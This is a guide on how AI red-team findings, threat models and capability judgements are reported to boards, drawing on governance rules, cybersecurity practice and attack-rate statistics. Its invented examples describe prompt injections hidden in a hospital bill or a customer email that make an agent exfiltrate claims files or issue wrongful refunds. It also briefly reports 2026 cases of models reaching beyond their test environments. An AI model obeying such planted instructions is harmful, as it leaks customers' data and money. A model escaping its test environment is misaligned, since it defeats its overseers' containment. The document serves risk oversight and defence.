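# Reporting technical AI risk findings to boards and risk committees

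## What AI testers find and what a board must decide

Companies that build or use artificial intelligence pay people to look for ways it could do harm. These testers report technical findings, such as how often an attack worked, who might attempt one, and what a model can do. A company's directors have to act on these findings, though many have never run such a test. Reporting AI risk to a board means presenting the findings in a form directors can use to make decisions.

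A board of directors supervises a company's executives. It meets a few times a year and works from papers that the executives' staff prepare. In large companies, a smaller group of directors, called a risk or audit committee, often handles the detail and reports back to the full board.

### Findings, threat models and capability judgements

In this invented example, a travel insurer uses an AI agent, a program that takes actions as well as answering questions, to read customers' emails, look up their claims and send replies. The insurer has a red team, which is a group of people or programs that attack a system on its owner's behalf to find how it fails. The red team hides an instruction in a scanned hospital bill, telling the agent to send the ten latest claims files to an outside address. The team submits the bill 200 times, and the agent follows the instruction 14 times.

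That is a finding, a single test result that describes what the testers tried, under what conditions, and what happened. The 14 in 200, or 7%, is an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieved a stated goal, and the 200 is its denominator. The finding shows that the attack works on this system, set up this way, but not whether anyone outside the company would try it.

For that, the insurer needs a threat model, which is an account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and what stands in the way. The threat might be a fraud gang that wants medical and bank details, buys a cheap policy and files a claim with a doctored bill. A filter on outgoing mail and a clerk who checks every message with an attachment stand in the gang's way. Each is a safeguard, a measure meant to prevent or limit a harm. The residual risk is the risk that remains after accounting for the safeguards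 that work. A threat model can be sensible without any testing, but this is also its weakness, because somebody had to guess at the gang's motives and at any step nobody tried.

A capability judgement is a conclusion about what the model itself can do. For example, testers at the company that built it might conclude, after a long set of exercises, that it can find and exploit flaws in ordinary business software without expert help. Even though no real company was attacked and no safeguard failed, this judgement changes which threat models deserve attention, because a gang that used to need a skilled programmer may now need only a subscription to the model. Developers also set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability defined in advance at which stronger safeguards become due. A judgement that a model has reached one can commit a company to expense and delay before any harm has occurred.

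A report can easily present one of these as another. A slide that lists the 7% under "risk of data theft" presents a finding as a threat model. A developer's assurance that its model lacks dangerous hacking skills should not reassure the insurer about the hospital bill, because forwarding an email requires no hacking skills.

Testers often give each finding a severity rating, a label such as "critical" or a score such as 9.1 that ranks it by how bad it is. Engineers can use the rating to decide what to repair first, but a director who reads "critical" still does not know what to vote for.

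### What a board can do with them

A board can approve or delay a release, pay for engineers to make a technical fix (such as rewriting a mail filter), accept the risk, ask for outside review, or demand a date by which the problem will be solved. Each of these decisions requires different information.

A delay is worthwhile only if something will change during the wait, so the directors need to know what the engineers would do with six more weeks. They also need to know how much a fix would cost and how much residual risk it would remove. The insurer might compare a better filter with removing the agent's ability to send attachments, which costs almost nothing but makes the product a little worse.

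Accepting a risk means comparing it with the company's risk appetite, the amount and kind of risk the board has said it will accept. A board that has never stated its risk appetite has to improvise one in the meeting, usually with a launch date already set. Outside review makes sense when directors doubt the testing itself, because the testers may not have tried hard enough or their employer may have had reasons to prefer a mild result. The reviewer is then an external evaluator, an organisation outside the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's claims. Demanding a date for a repair is the most modest of these powers. It works if the minutes name the person responsible, the repair, and the day the board will hear whether it worked.

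The insurer's one finding, the 7% figure, could support nearly any of these choices but doesn't determine which ones the board should make. For example, the board might allow the launch with the clerk's check in place, fund the filter, and ask for a retest in March.

### Three audiences

The board of an AI developer has the widest powers. It can hold back a model, order more training or testing, restrict who gets access, and approve the thresholds against which the company judges its own products. Any weakness it accepts also passes to every customer who builds on the model. The board needs capability judgements and threat models at least as much as individual findings, because many of the harms have not happened yet and would fall on people outside the company.

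Like the insurer's board, the board of a company that deploys AI made by others cannot retrain the model and may know little about how the developer trained it. It can decide whether to buy the model, which data and tools the system can reach, where a human must approve an action, what the contract requires the supplier to disclose, and when to switch the system off. To assess the model itself, directors depend on assurance reports, which are documents that give outside readers grounds for judging a safety claim. The most common is the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Some developers also publish periodic risk reports, in which they argue how much risk their models pose overall. Neither kind of report covers the insurer's mail filter, which only the insurer's own red team can test.

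A few developers have also set up special bodies beside or above the ordinary board. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that its Safety and Security Committee, which is made up of directors, could delay a model's release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure in October 2025 on terms that kept the committee under the non-profit foundation that controls the company and let the committee require safeguards and halt a release.

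Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust does not vote on releases. Its trustees hold no financial stake in the company, and their main power is to elect directors, eventually a majority of the board. In the 2024 version of its scaling policy, however, Anthropic committed to showing the board and the Trust the documents behind certain decisions before going ahead. Testers can therefore use a report to OpenAI's committee to ask for a halt, while the same report to Anthropic's trustees can only inform their view of the directors they have chosen or might replace. This comparison covers formal powers, not how independent or well informed these bodies are in practice.

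### The White House Accord

This became more urgent in 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments, in some cases into other organisations' systems. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported a September poll in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

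On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business, now listed among the signatories as SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI in general. The two-page text asks companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most advanced ones, to build four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes in turn:

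1. Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their makers intend) during training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls, monitoring and detection work, and whether the company remedies the problems they turn up.
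3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the teams running the controls, receives reports from them and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company remedies the problems.

The board committee has the hardest reading job in this scheme because its members receive technical reports from several sources, which may disagree, and must satisfy themselves that a repair has worked. The wording also calls for a committee of the board. Anthropic's Trust is not a board committee, so it would not meet this requirement by itself.

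The Accord is voluntary. Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump told journalists it was morally binding and AI firms should police themselves. But the signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The September text had no deadlines. The companies agreed some on 3 December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out all five:

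| What each company undertook | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up its own staff team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for building technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring basic in-house standards for the controls into force | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent directors, as a committee, to check that the company is keeping to the Accord | 31 January 2027 |

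The last line is weaker than the rest. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says each company "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet". Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Under these dates, a company that does no more than keep to the timetable could convene its committee when its auditor is one month into the job and its internal standards are due the same day. Directors would then be reviewing plans, but they could still use the meeting to decide what they want to see next, and by when.

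### Directors' duties in Delaware

Directors have legal duties regardless of the Accord. Many large American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have defined the oversight a board owes its shareholders. Under the *Caremark* decision of 1996, the starting point for this duty, directors must make a good-faith effort to ensure that a system exists for bringing them important information. Later rulings established that directors can fail in this duty in two ways, by putting no such system in place or by having one and consciously ignoring the information it provides.

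The facts of *Marchand v. Barnhill*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 2019, closely resemble the situation of an AI company. Tests had found listeria in the plants of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker, and managers knew. In 2015 an outbreak killed three people. According to the shareholder's complaint, the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety, and no rule requiring managers to report such results to the directors. The minutes contained no sign that the bad tests had ever come up. The court reasoned that food safety was central to a company whose only product was ice cream, and it let the suit go ahead.

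A developer whose red team finds a serious weakness, and whose board never hears of it, would look rather similar. The claim is still very hard to win, because the shareholder must show bad faith, not just carelessness or a decision that turned out badly. Delaware's courts have also been readier to apply the duty where a company broke the law than where it misjudged a business risk. In 2009, for example, the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim of this kind against Citigroup's directors over losses on subprime mortgages. This gives directors a reason beyond the fines to care about AI statutes, which make a safety lapse a breach of law.

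### California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. Its heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue, with affiliates, above $500 million. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company, how it uses outside assessors, and what internal governance ensures that these processes are carried out.

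The developer must also publish, with each new model, a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It must report critical safety incidents to the same office. Materially false or misleading statements about these risks are unlawful unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Penalties can be up to $1 million per violation.

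The California act rarely mentions directors. It does not require them to approve the framework or read a risk assessment, and it gives them no right to see test results. Directors appear in the whistleblower provisions, which require a large developer to let staff who work on these risks raise concerns anonymously. The developer must share those concerns and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone accused in a concern.

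The act also covers less than its reputation suggests. It counts a single incident as catastrophic only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion in damage. According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the law did not cover the OpenAI hack of 2026 at all.

Tougher rules may come. The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), includes recommendations for state-set baseline standards, compulsory independent testing and the power to order an emergency shutdown. These were proposals as of November. California has enacted two laws on AI auditing, but neither requires developers to undergo an audit, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). New York and Illinois have passed frontier-AI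 laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The European Union is more explicit about who inside the company is responsible for what. Its AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. One way to comply is to sign the safety chapter of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing is voluntary, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance another way.

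According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), Commitment 8 of the Code requires a provider to define and allocate responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance, and to describe the allocation in its safety framework. Oversight would typically go to a board's risk or audit committee, and ownership to the executives who run research or products. A chief risk officer might handle support and monitoring, and internal audit might provide assurance. The company's management bodies must also oversee whether the people in these roles have adequate staff, money, computing power and access to information. A risk committee can cite the requirement on access to information if executives are slow to share test results.

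Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission's AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information on 24 August. Uuk (2026) wrote in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

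SB 53 and Commitment 8 apply to developers, so the travel insurer's directors get no quarterly disclosures or prescribed allocation of roles under them. The directors have their general duty of oversight, any requirements from their industry's regulator, and the terms they can negotiate with the supplier.

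## What cybersecurity reporting has taught boards

The insurer's directors can learn from cybersecurity, where boards have depended for decades on specialists whose work they cannot check. The specialist is usually the chief information security officer (CISO), who is in charge of protecting a company's computers and data. Like an AI tester, a CISO has many technical results to report, perhaps half an hour on the agenda, and an audience of mostly lawyers, accountants and former chief executives.

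### Start from the decision

A board paper works better when the CISO starts from the decision the directors face. A CISO who starts from the results tends to report whatever the security tools happen to count. Suppose the insurer's board must decide in March whether the claims agent may keep sending attachments. The paper needs the result of the hospital-bill test with the mail filter and the clerk in place, the cost of doing without attachments, and the date by which engineers could finish a better filter. It doesn't need the number of attacks the red team tried last quarter or the findings unrelated to email.

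If the board is setting next year's testing budget instead, directors need to know which of the agent's powers nobody has tested and what testing them would cost. They need almost none of that other information.

A routine update that needs no decision from the board is still worth reading if it states the level at which management would ask for one. The cybersecurity guides call this level a tolerance.

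### What the guides ask for

The UK government's *Cyber Governance Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary list of actions for the boards of medium and large organisations. Under the Code, directors define the organisation's appetite for cyber risk and require formal reports at least quarterly. They also choose which metrics to track and agree a tolerance for each, based on that appetite. When a metric falls outside its tolerance, somebody must either act or ask the board to change the limit.

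The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's technical authority on cyber security, first published a toolkit for boards in 2019 and relaunched it in March 2023, according to *NCSC relaunches board cyber toolkit*, from the accountancy body ACCA. The current version, NCSC's *Cyber Security Toolkit for Boards*, is a set of explanatory resources for carrying out the Code. The sample questions in NCSC's *Board Toolkit 101* come with a warning to treat them as a starting point and not a checklist.

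The American equivalent, the *Director's Handbook on Cyber-Risk Oversight* (2026), is longer and more concerned with money. The National Association of Corporate Directors, a membership body for board members, released the fifth edition in April with the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group. The handbook advises boards to state their risk appetite in business or financial terms, with numbers where possible. It says management should report at least quarterly, and immediately after any material incident. The reports should cover the top risk scenarios with their likelihood and cost, how exposure compares with the risk appetite, progress on repairs, and the trend from year to year. The handbook also suggests that directors study a few scenarios closely, such as ransomware on core systems, and ask where the gaps are in each and when management will close them.

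The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)'s 2023 cybersecurity rule governs what companies tell investors. The eCFR text of *§ 229.106 (Item 106) Cybersecurity*, current in June 2026, requires a listed company to describe how its board oversees cyber risk, name any committee responsible, and explain how that committee learns about the risks. The rule doesn't prescribe metrics, and a company with a poor process can comply by describing it accurately.

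Even this modest rule is under pressure. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, SEC chair Atkins (2026) invited comments by 13 April on cutting back the wider set of disclosure requirements that includes it. According to the legal blog freewritings.law, five banking and securities associations replied that the SEC should rescind or narrow the cyber rule because no other risk has a stand-alone disclosure requirement of this kind.

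### How well directors and security chiefs understand each other

In a 2023 Harvard Business Review article, Keri Pearlson, who researches cybersecurity management at MIT, and Lucia Milică of Proofpoint reported on a survey of 600 directors. In the survey, 69% said they saw eye to eye with their CISO, but only 47% sat on boards that dealt with the CISO regularly. When Proofpoint put a similar question to 1,400 CISOs in 2022, about half felt that their board saw eye to eye with them. The two groups came from different companies, so the gap does not show that particular directors and CISOs misunderstood each other. Proofpoint sells security products and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

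Later surveys support this. *Boards Need a More Active Approach to Cybersecurity* (Barsky and Pearlson, 2025) describes a survey in which many executives thought their cybersecurity funding was adequate, but only a minority thought their board was proactive or innovative about cyber threats. In a 2025 NACD survey, 43% of 158 public company directors and 56% of 85 private company directors said it was "very" or "extremely" important to improve the quality of management's cyber reporting over the following year.

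*Inexpert Supervision*, a field study in the journal Management Science, drew on interviews with 20 directors, 11 executives responsible for security and 7 consultants. Five of the directors had worked in cybersecurity. All five thought expertise substantially affected the questions a director asks, and so did 12 of the 13 executives and consultants whose views the researchers could classify. Only 3 of 13 non-expert directors agreed. One of the experts called a typical CISO's briefing "a dialogue of the deaf", in which the directors nod and thank the speaker but have understood nothing.

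The non-experts read the guides, took training and asked the recommended questions. A consultant explained that this was not enough, because anyone can look up a first question, but the useful ones are the second to the fifth, which depend on the previous answer. Some boards therefore relied on the CISO to tell them what a good security programme looks like and what they should see in reports. One CISO gave the board a list of questions to ask him or her.

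This makes it easy for a CISO to make the results look better than they are. The researchers asked another 33 CISOs what share of their peers filter board reports to make themselves or their superiors look better, and the median answer was 40%. The group was small and was estimating other people's behaviour, but all except one put the share above zero.

The study is limited evidence for putting experts on boards. The researchers found interviewees through other interviewees, and people with cybersecurity careers have a reason to think those careers are valuable. Nobody measured whether the expert directors' companies suffered fewer breaches. In one case, however, an expert director pressed for an outside review that colleagues saw no need for, and the CISO admitted that the company would not have done it otherwise.

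Even counting the boards that have a cybersecurity expert is hard. The same researchers checked 1,000 companies' shareholder documents and found that fewer than 15% disclosed a director with cybersecurity expertise. In a chapter of the NACD handbook, Bew and Hynes of the accounting firm EY report that 74% of large companies list cybersecurity skills in at least one director's biography. The samples differ, and a line in a biography may be weak evidence of expertise.

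Newer work suggests slow progress at best. For *Recommendations for Advancing Cybersecurity Governance in the Boardroom*, Proudfoot, Cram and colleagues (2026) interviewed 42 directors, board advisers and executives and found that old problems persist while new threats arrive. In *Boards Are Falling Short on Cybersecurity*, Proudfoot and Madnick (2026), both members of that team, blame a lack of expertise, discussions of AI that leave out security, and a habit of mistaking regulatory compliance for safety. Writing in Harvard Business Review (2026), they advise directors to judge security briefings partly on clarity, relevance and accessibility.

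An AI tester should assume that the insurer's board will not ask the follow-up question, and should answer it in the paper. If the paper reports that a filter stops most attacks, it should also explain what happens to the rest. Somebody other than the head of testing should help choose the measures, since otherwise the testers decide how their own work is judged.

### Activity measures and decision measures

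An activity measure counts what staff or attackers did, such as attacks blocked, tests run or employees trained. A decision measure shows where the company stands against a limit, so directors can tell whether they need to act. The NACD handbook opens with a figure of 600 million cyberattacks a day worldwide, which might persuade a director that the subject matters but doesn't help them decide what to approve.

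Gregory Touhill of Carnegie Mellon University wrote the handbook's sample metrics, which are much more useful because nearly all of them have targets. For example, fewer than 5% of critical vulnerabilities should be more than 30 days old, and more than 98% of critical systems should require a second proof of identity at login. If 12% of a company's critical vulnerabilities are more than 30 days old, the company is late with its repairs, and its board can ask whether the cause is money, staff or a supplier. Touhill offers the targets as examples, and a board should set its own. Which vulnerabilities count as critical also depends on a scoring system such as CVSS, which rates software flaws by severity and has its own problems.

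AI testing produces plenty of activity measures. The insurer's red team might start with the figures on the left of this invented table:

| What the testers count | What the board can use | What the board might do |
|---|---|---|
| The red team ran 4,000 attacks this quarter. | The agent can take 12 actions that move money or customers' data. The team has tested 9 since the last model update. The limit is all 12. | Switch off the other 3 until the team has tested them. |
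| Engineers closed 39 of 46 findings. | Of the 8 findings that expose customers' data, 2 are past the 30-day limit for repairs. The older has been open for 74 days. | Pay for the repairs, or restrict the agent in the meantime. |
| The hospital-bill attack worked 7% of the time. | With the mail filter and the clerk in place, 1 attempt in 200 got files out of the company. The board's limit for this test is zero. | Take away attachments, or vote to accept the risk. |

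The 7% measures a result, not just effort, but it describes the agent before any safeguard has acted. The red team had to repeat the test with the filter on and the clerk working to get the figure beside it.

All three conversions need more than the testers' logs. The product team has to list the 12 actions, somebody has to sort the findings by what they expose, and the board has to set the limits. This extra work may be one reason activity measures are still used.

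Activity measures are still useful as supporting detail. A report of no serious findings means little if the red team spent only two days looking, so a board should see the amount of testing next to the result.

Decision measures can also mislead. One of Touhill's targets is that fewer than 2% of employees click on a fake phishing email, but a security team can meet it by sending emails that are easier to spot as fake. A red team can similarly lower an attack success rate by trying weaker attacks. Testers can guard against this by using one fixed set of attacks to compare results over time and reporting new attacks separately.

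### Estimating losses with FAIR

Directors weigh most other risks in money. The best-known method for doing this with cybersecurity risk is FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), which Jack Jones developed while he was CISO of the American insurer Nationwide. Jones says he could only answer "lots" when an executive asked how much risk the company had, and "less" when asked how much it would have after spending the millions he wanted.

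FAIR defines risk by how often a loss is likely to happen and how much it is likely to cost:

*expected loss per year = loss events per year × cost of each event*

The analyst first describes one specific event, such as ransomware that shuts down the insurer's claims system. Its frequency is the number of attempts a year multiplied by the share that succeed. A red team's attack success rate may be a poor estimate of that share, because the team's attempts may not resemble a criminal's. The cost includes immediate losses, such as idle staff and recovery expenses, and later ones that depend on how others react, such as fines, lawsuits and departing customers.

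Each input is a range. The analyst might estimate that the shutdown will happen between 0.05 and 0.3 times a year (once in 20 years to about once in three) and will cost between $400,000 and $6 million. Multiplying the two low ends gives $20,000 a year, and multiplying the two high ends gives $1.8 million. Both results are unlikely because each requires both inputs to be at the same end of their ranges. So a computer draws values from the ranges, adds up the losses for a simulated year, and repeats this thousands of times. The resulting curve shows the chance of losing more than any given sum in a year. A board can compare this with a risk appetite such as "no more than a 1 in 20 chance of losing $3 million".

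The method makes different risks comparable and lets directors weigh a repair against its price. It also requires the analyst to describe an actual event, whereas a risk can be marked red on a chart without one. NACD similarly tells boards to ask for the top risks by probable frequency and financial impact. Nick Sanna, who wrote that chapter with two others, founded the FAIR Institute and is president of SAFE Security, which sells software for such estimates.

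Critics object that the inputs are guesses. Nobody knows how often ransomware will shut down this particular insurer, and a simulation cannot add knowledge that the analyst lacked. The simulation may even do harm, because readers can mistake a dollar figure with a probability curve for a measurement.

Defenders of numerical ranges reply that a rating of "high" depends on the same guesses but leaves them unstated. When the ranges are written down, directors can dispute them and the company can compare them with later events. A decision may also need less precision than critics assume. Suppose better backups would cost $150,000 a year and reduce the cost of a typical shutdown from $2 million to $600,000. They would save $1.4 million per shutdown, so they would pay for themselves if shutdowns happened more often than about once every nine years. The directors only have to judge whether shutdowns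 are likely to be more frequent than that, and they can ask what similar insurers have experienced.

The reply is convincing for choices like this one, where the company is weighing a repair against its cost and other firms' losses give some idea of how often such losses happen. It is weaker when a company adds up dozens of such estimates and presents the total as its cyber risk. NACD suggests asking whether anyone independent has validated the model. A company's own records cannot validate estimates of losses that it suffers once in 20 years.

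### What does not carry over to AI

An analyst estimating the cost of ransomware can use insurance claims, court settlements and years of published breaches. There is much less data on AI failures, and the 2026 cases of models leaving their test environments are too few and too varied to give a yearly frequency. A FAIR estimate for a new kind of AI failure may have a range so wide that it supports any decision. In that case, describing the scenario and the safeguards against it, without a dollar figure, is more honest.

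Trends are also harder to read because suppliers replace AI models every few months. The cybersecurity guides recommend that boards watch the same measures from quarter to quarter, which makes sense when the company's systems change slowly. If the insurer's attack success rate falls from 7% to 3% between March and June, the filter may have improved, or the supplier may have changed the model. The red team can separate the two effects by running the same attacks on the old and new models with the same filter, if the old model is still available. The board's paper should give the model version and test date for each figure.

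Many software flaws produce the same failure every time they receive the same input, so an engineer can make a repair and check it with one test. The hospital-bill attack, however, succeeds 7% of the time. If the red team tried it ten more times on an unrepaired agent, there would still be about a 48% chance of seeing no failures (0.93 to the tenth power). A finding marked "closed" after a handful of clean runs may therefore still be unrepaired.

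Often there is also no patch in the usual sense. When a language model obeys instructions hidden in a document, engineers can't fix it by rewriting a faulty line of code, because no identifiable line causes the behaviour. More training may make the behaviour rarer, but a reworded attack may bring it back. Reports therefore have to replace time to fix, one of the best measures in cybersecurity, with time to contain, which is how long the company takes to remove a tool, add a human check or switch the agent off. The weakness may remain for as long as the insurer uses the model, so the board has to decide how much an agent with that weakness should be allowed to do.

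The most serious difference is how much of the harm falls on people outside the company. FAIR measures losses to the company doing the analysis. If the insurer's agent leaks medical records, the customers' distress counts only so far as it leads to fines, lawsuits or lost business. FAIR has the same problem with ordinary data breaches, but it is much larger for an AI developer. If a criminal used the developer's model to shut down a hospital, patients might die while the developer paid little or nothing, and the risk would rank below a billing failure in a FAIR estimate. A developer's board therefore needs a separate account of harm to outsiders, stated in numbers of people and kinds of injury, with its own limit.

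## Turning a test result into a statement about risk

An attack success rate describes what happened in a test. A board also needs to know what the rate implies for customers, money or lives, and each step in working that out adds an assumption that could be wrong. In an invented example, an online furniture shop uses an AI agent that reads customers' emails and can issue refunds. The shop's red team sends the agent 300 hostile emails, and 6 times the agent refunds money that the shop doesn't owe.

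### The rate and its interval

Six in 300 is 2%. If the red team repeated the test tomorrow, it might get 3 successes or 10, because the agent's replies vary and the team would write a different batch of emails. Statisticians express this with a 95% interval, a range worked out by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 such tests. For 6 in 300, the interval runs from about 0.9% to 4.3%. (This is the Wilson method. The more cautious Clopper–Pearson method gives 0.7% to 4.3%, which would not change any decision here.)

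The width of the interval depends mostly on the number of attempts. One success in 50 is also 2%, but its interval runs from about 0.4% to 10.5%. Tests of dangerous capabilities are often much smaller, because each run is long and expensive. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) discusses a test in which a model tries to break into a simulated company network in 32 steps. One model completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 runs, and the exact interval for that result is 3% to 56%. A director who sees only "20%" can't tell that the result is consistent both with an attack that rarely works and with one that works more often than it fails.

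The interval covers only the luck of the draw. It would be just as narrow if the red team had been incompetent.

### Repeated attempts

A fraudster can send more than one email. If each has a 2% chance of working, each has a 98% chance of failing, and the chance that 50 in a row all fail is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 36%. The chance of at least one success is the remaining 64%. For any success rate *p* and number of tries *k*, the formula is:

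*chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k*

At the shop's 2% rate, the chance of at least one success is 18% in 10 tries and 98% in 200. Because the rate is uncertain, this chance is too. For 50 tries, it is about 36% at the low end of the rate's interval and 89% at the high end.

The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of working, whatever happened before, and this assumption can easily be wrong. Suppose the red team's 300 emails were 30 different messages sent ten times each, and all six successes came from one message. That message works 60% of the time, and the other 29 may never work. The overall success rate is still 2%, but a fraudster's chance of success depends on how they choose messages. A fraudster who picks one at random and keeps resending it has only about a 3% chance of ever succeeding. One who picks again at random for every email has a 64% chance over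 50 tries. One who learns from a friend which message works has an 84% chance over just two tries.

Published results show the same problem. Gray Swan, a security firm, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (released in November 2025) against strong prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the success rates for 1, 10 and 100 attempts, which can be compared with the formula:

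| Attempts | Measured success rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The formula is nearly right for ten attempts but badly wrong for a hundred, probably because some of the attackers' goals were much harder to achieve than others. Even so, the 4.7% alone would mislead a reader far more than the formula would.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, also gives prompt injection results for one attempt and for many. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based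 prompt injection* reports a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test for Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

The shop should therefore measure success over as many tries as a real fraudster would get. It can also limit the number of tries. If it froze an account after five suspicious emails, and fraudsters could not easily open new accounts, each fraudster's chance of success under the formula would fall from 64% to about 10%.

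### From attempts to losses

To estimate losses, the shop needs a threat model with numbers in it. Its fraud team estimates that the agent will receive 2,000 hostile emails a year. The red team ran its test with the shop's payment check switched off, and that check fails to stop about a quarter of wrongful refunds. The average wrongful refund is $4,000. Then:

*2,000 emails × 2% that fool the agent × 25% missed by the check = 10 losses a year*

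*10 losses × $4,000 = $40,000 a year*

FAIR uses the same frequency-times-cost calculation. Even if every input were exactly right, the number of losses would vary from year to year, usually between about 4 and 17.

The inputs are not exactly right, so the analyst should change them one at a time, keeping the others fixed, to see which matters most:

| Input | Estimate | Plausible range | Yearly loss over that range | Basis |
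|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile emails a year | 2,000 | 500 to 20,000 | $10,000 to $400,000 | The fraud team's guess |
| Share that fool the agent | 2% | 0.9% to 4.3% | $18,000 to $86,000 | The red team's test |
| Share the payment check misses | 25% | 10% to 50% | $16,000 to $80,000 | A small audit of past refunds |
| Loss per wrongful refund | $4,000 | $1,000 to $8,000 | $10,000 to $80,000 | Order records |

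The estimate of losses depends most on the number of hostile emails, which the red team's test doesn't measure. Counting suspicious emails for a month would improve the estimate more than running another 900 attempts. If the rate stayed at 2%, those attempts would narrow the interval to about 1.3% to 3.0% but hardly improve the estimate of losses.

The board can also calculate a break-even point, as in the earlier example of the insurer's backups. Suppose a better payment check costs $15,000 a year and misses half as many wrongful refunds as the current one. It would cut the average cost of a hostile email from $20 (2% × 25% × $4,000) to $10, so it would pay for itself if the shop received more than 1,500 hostile emails a year.

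Changing one input at a time misses cases where inputs move together. An email persuasive enough to fool the agent may also give a plausible reason for the refund, which would help it past the payment check. The check might then miss 60% of these refunds, and the expected loss would be $96,000. The number of emails also depends on the success rate, because fraudsters will send more once they hear that the agent pays. The shop can test whether persuasive emails also get past the payment check by running the successful ones through it. It can limit the damage from a rise in fraudulent emails by capping the total that the agent can refund in a day.

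### Retesting after a fix

The engineers change the agent, the red team sends another 300 hostile emails, and none of them works. A slide that reports "0%" would give the test result accurately, but it would misleadingly suggest that no hostile email could work on the agent.

If the true success rate were 1%, 300 straight failures would still happen about 5% of the time, because 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times is about 0.05. The upper 95% limit on the rate is therefore about 1%. A shortcut called the rule of three puts this limit at about 3 divided by *n* after *n* attempts with no success. With the shop's other estimates unchanged, a rate of 1% would mean five losses and $20,000 a year. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the red team would need 3,000 attempts without a success.

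The fix almost certainly had some effect, because if the rate were still 2%, the chance of 300 straight failures would be only about 0.2%. But if the team reused its old emails, the engineers may have fixed only the agent's response to those messages, so the retest also needs new messages that differ from one another. If the 300 emails were 30 messages sent ten times each, the team has sampled only 30 messages, and by the rule of three, as many as 10% of similar messages could still work.

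The same arithmetic applies to headlines about AI products. The Decoder reported that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. This is an impressive result, but by the rule of three, the attack success rate in similar scenarios could still be as high as about 2.3%.

### What the test leaves out

These calculations assume that the test resembles real use. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that it often does not, because AI red teams concentrate on flaws in the model and neglect the software, users and procedures around it. For the refund agent, any one of four differences between the test and real use could matter more than the statistical interval.

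Real attackers may have more skill or time than the testers. Two employees who spent three days on the test may know less about refund fraud than people who make a living from it. The programmer Willison (2026) discussed an AI assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts to manipulate it. The rule of three would put the attack success rate below 0.05%, but only for attackers like those who had already tried. Willison wrote that the failed attempts did not guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail, and advised against using such systems where an attack could do irreversible damage.

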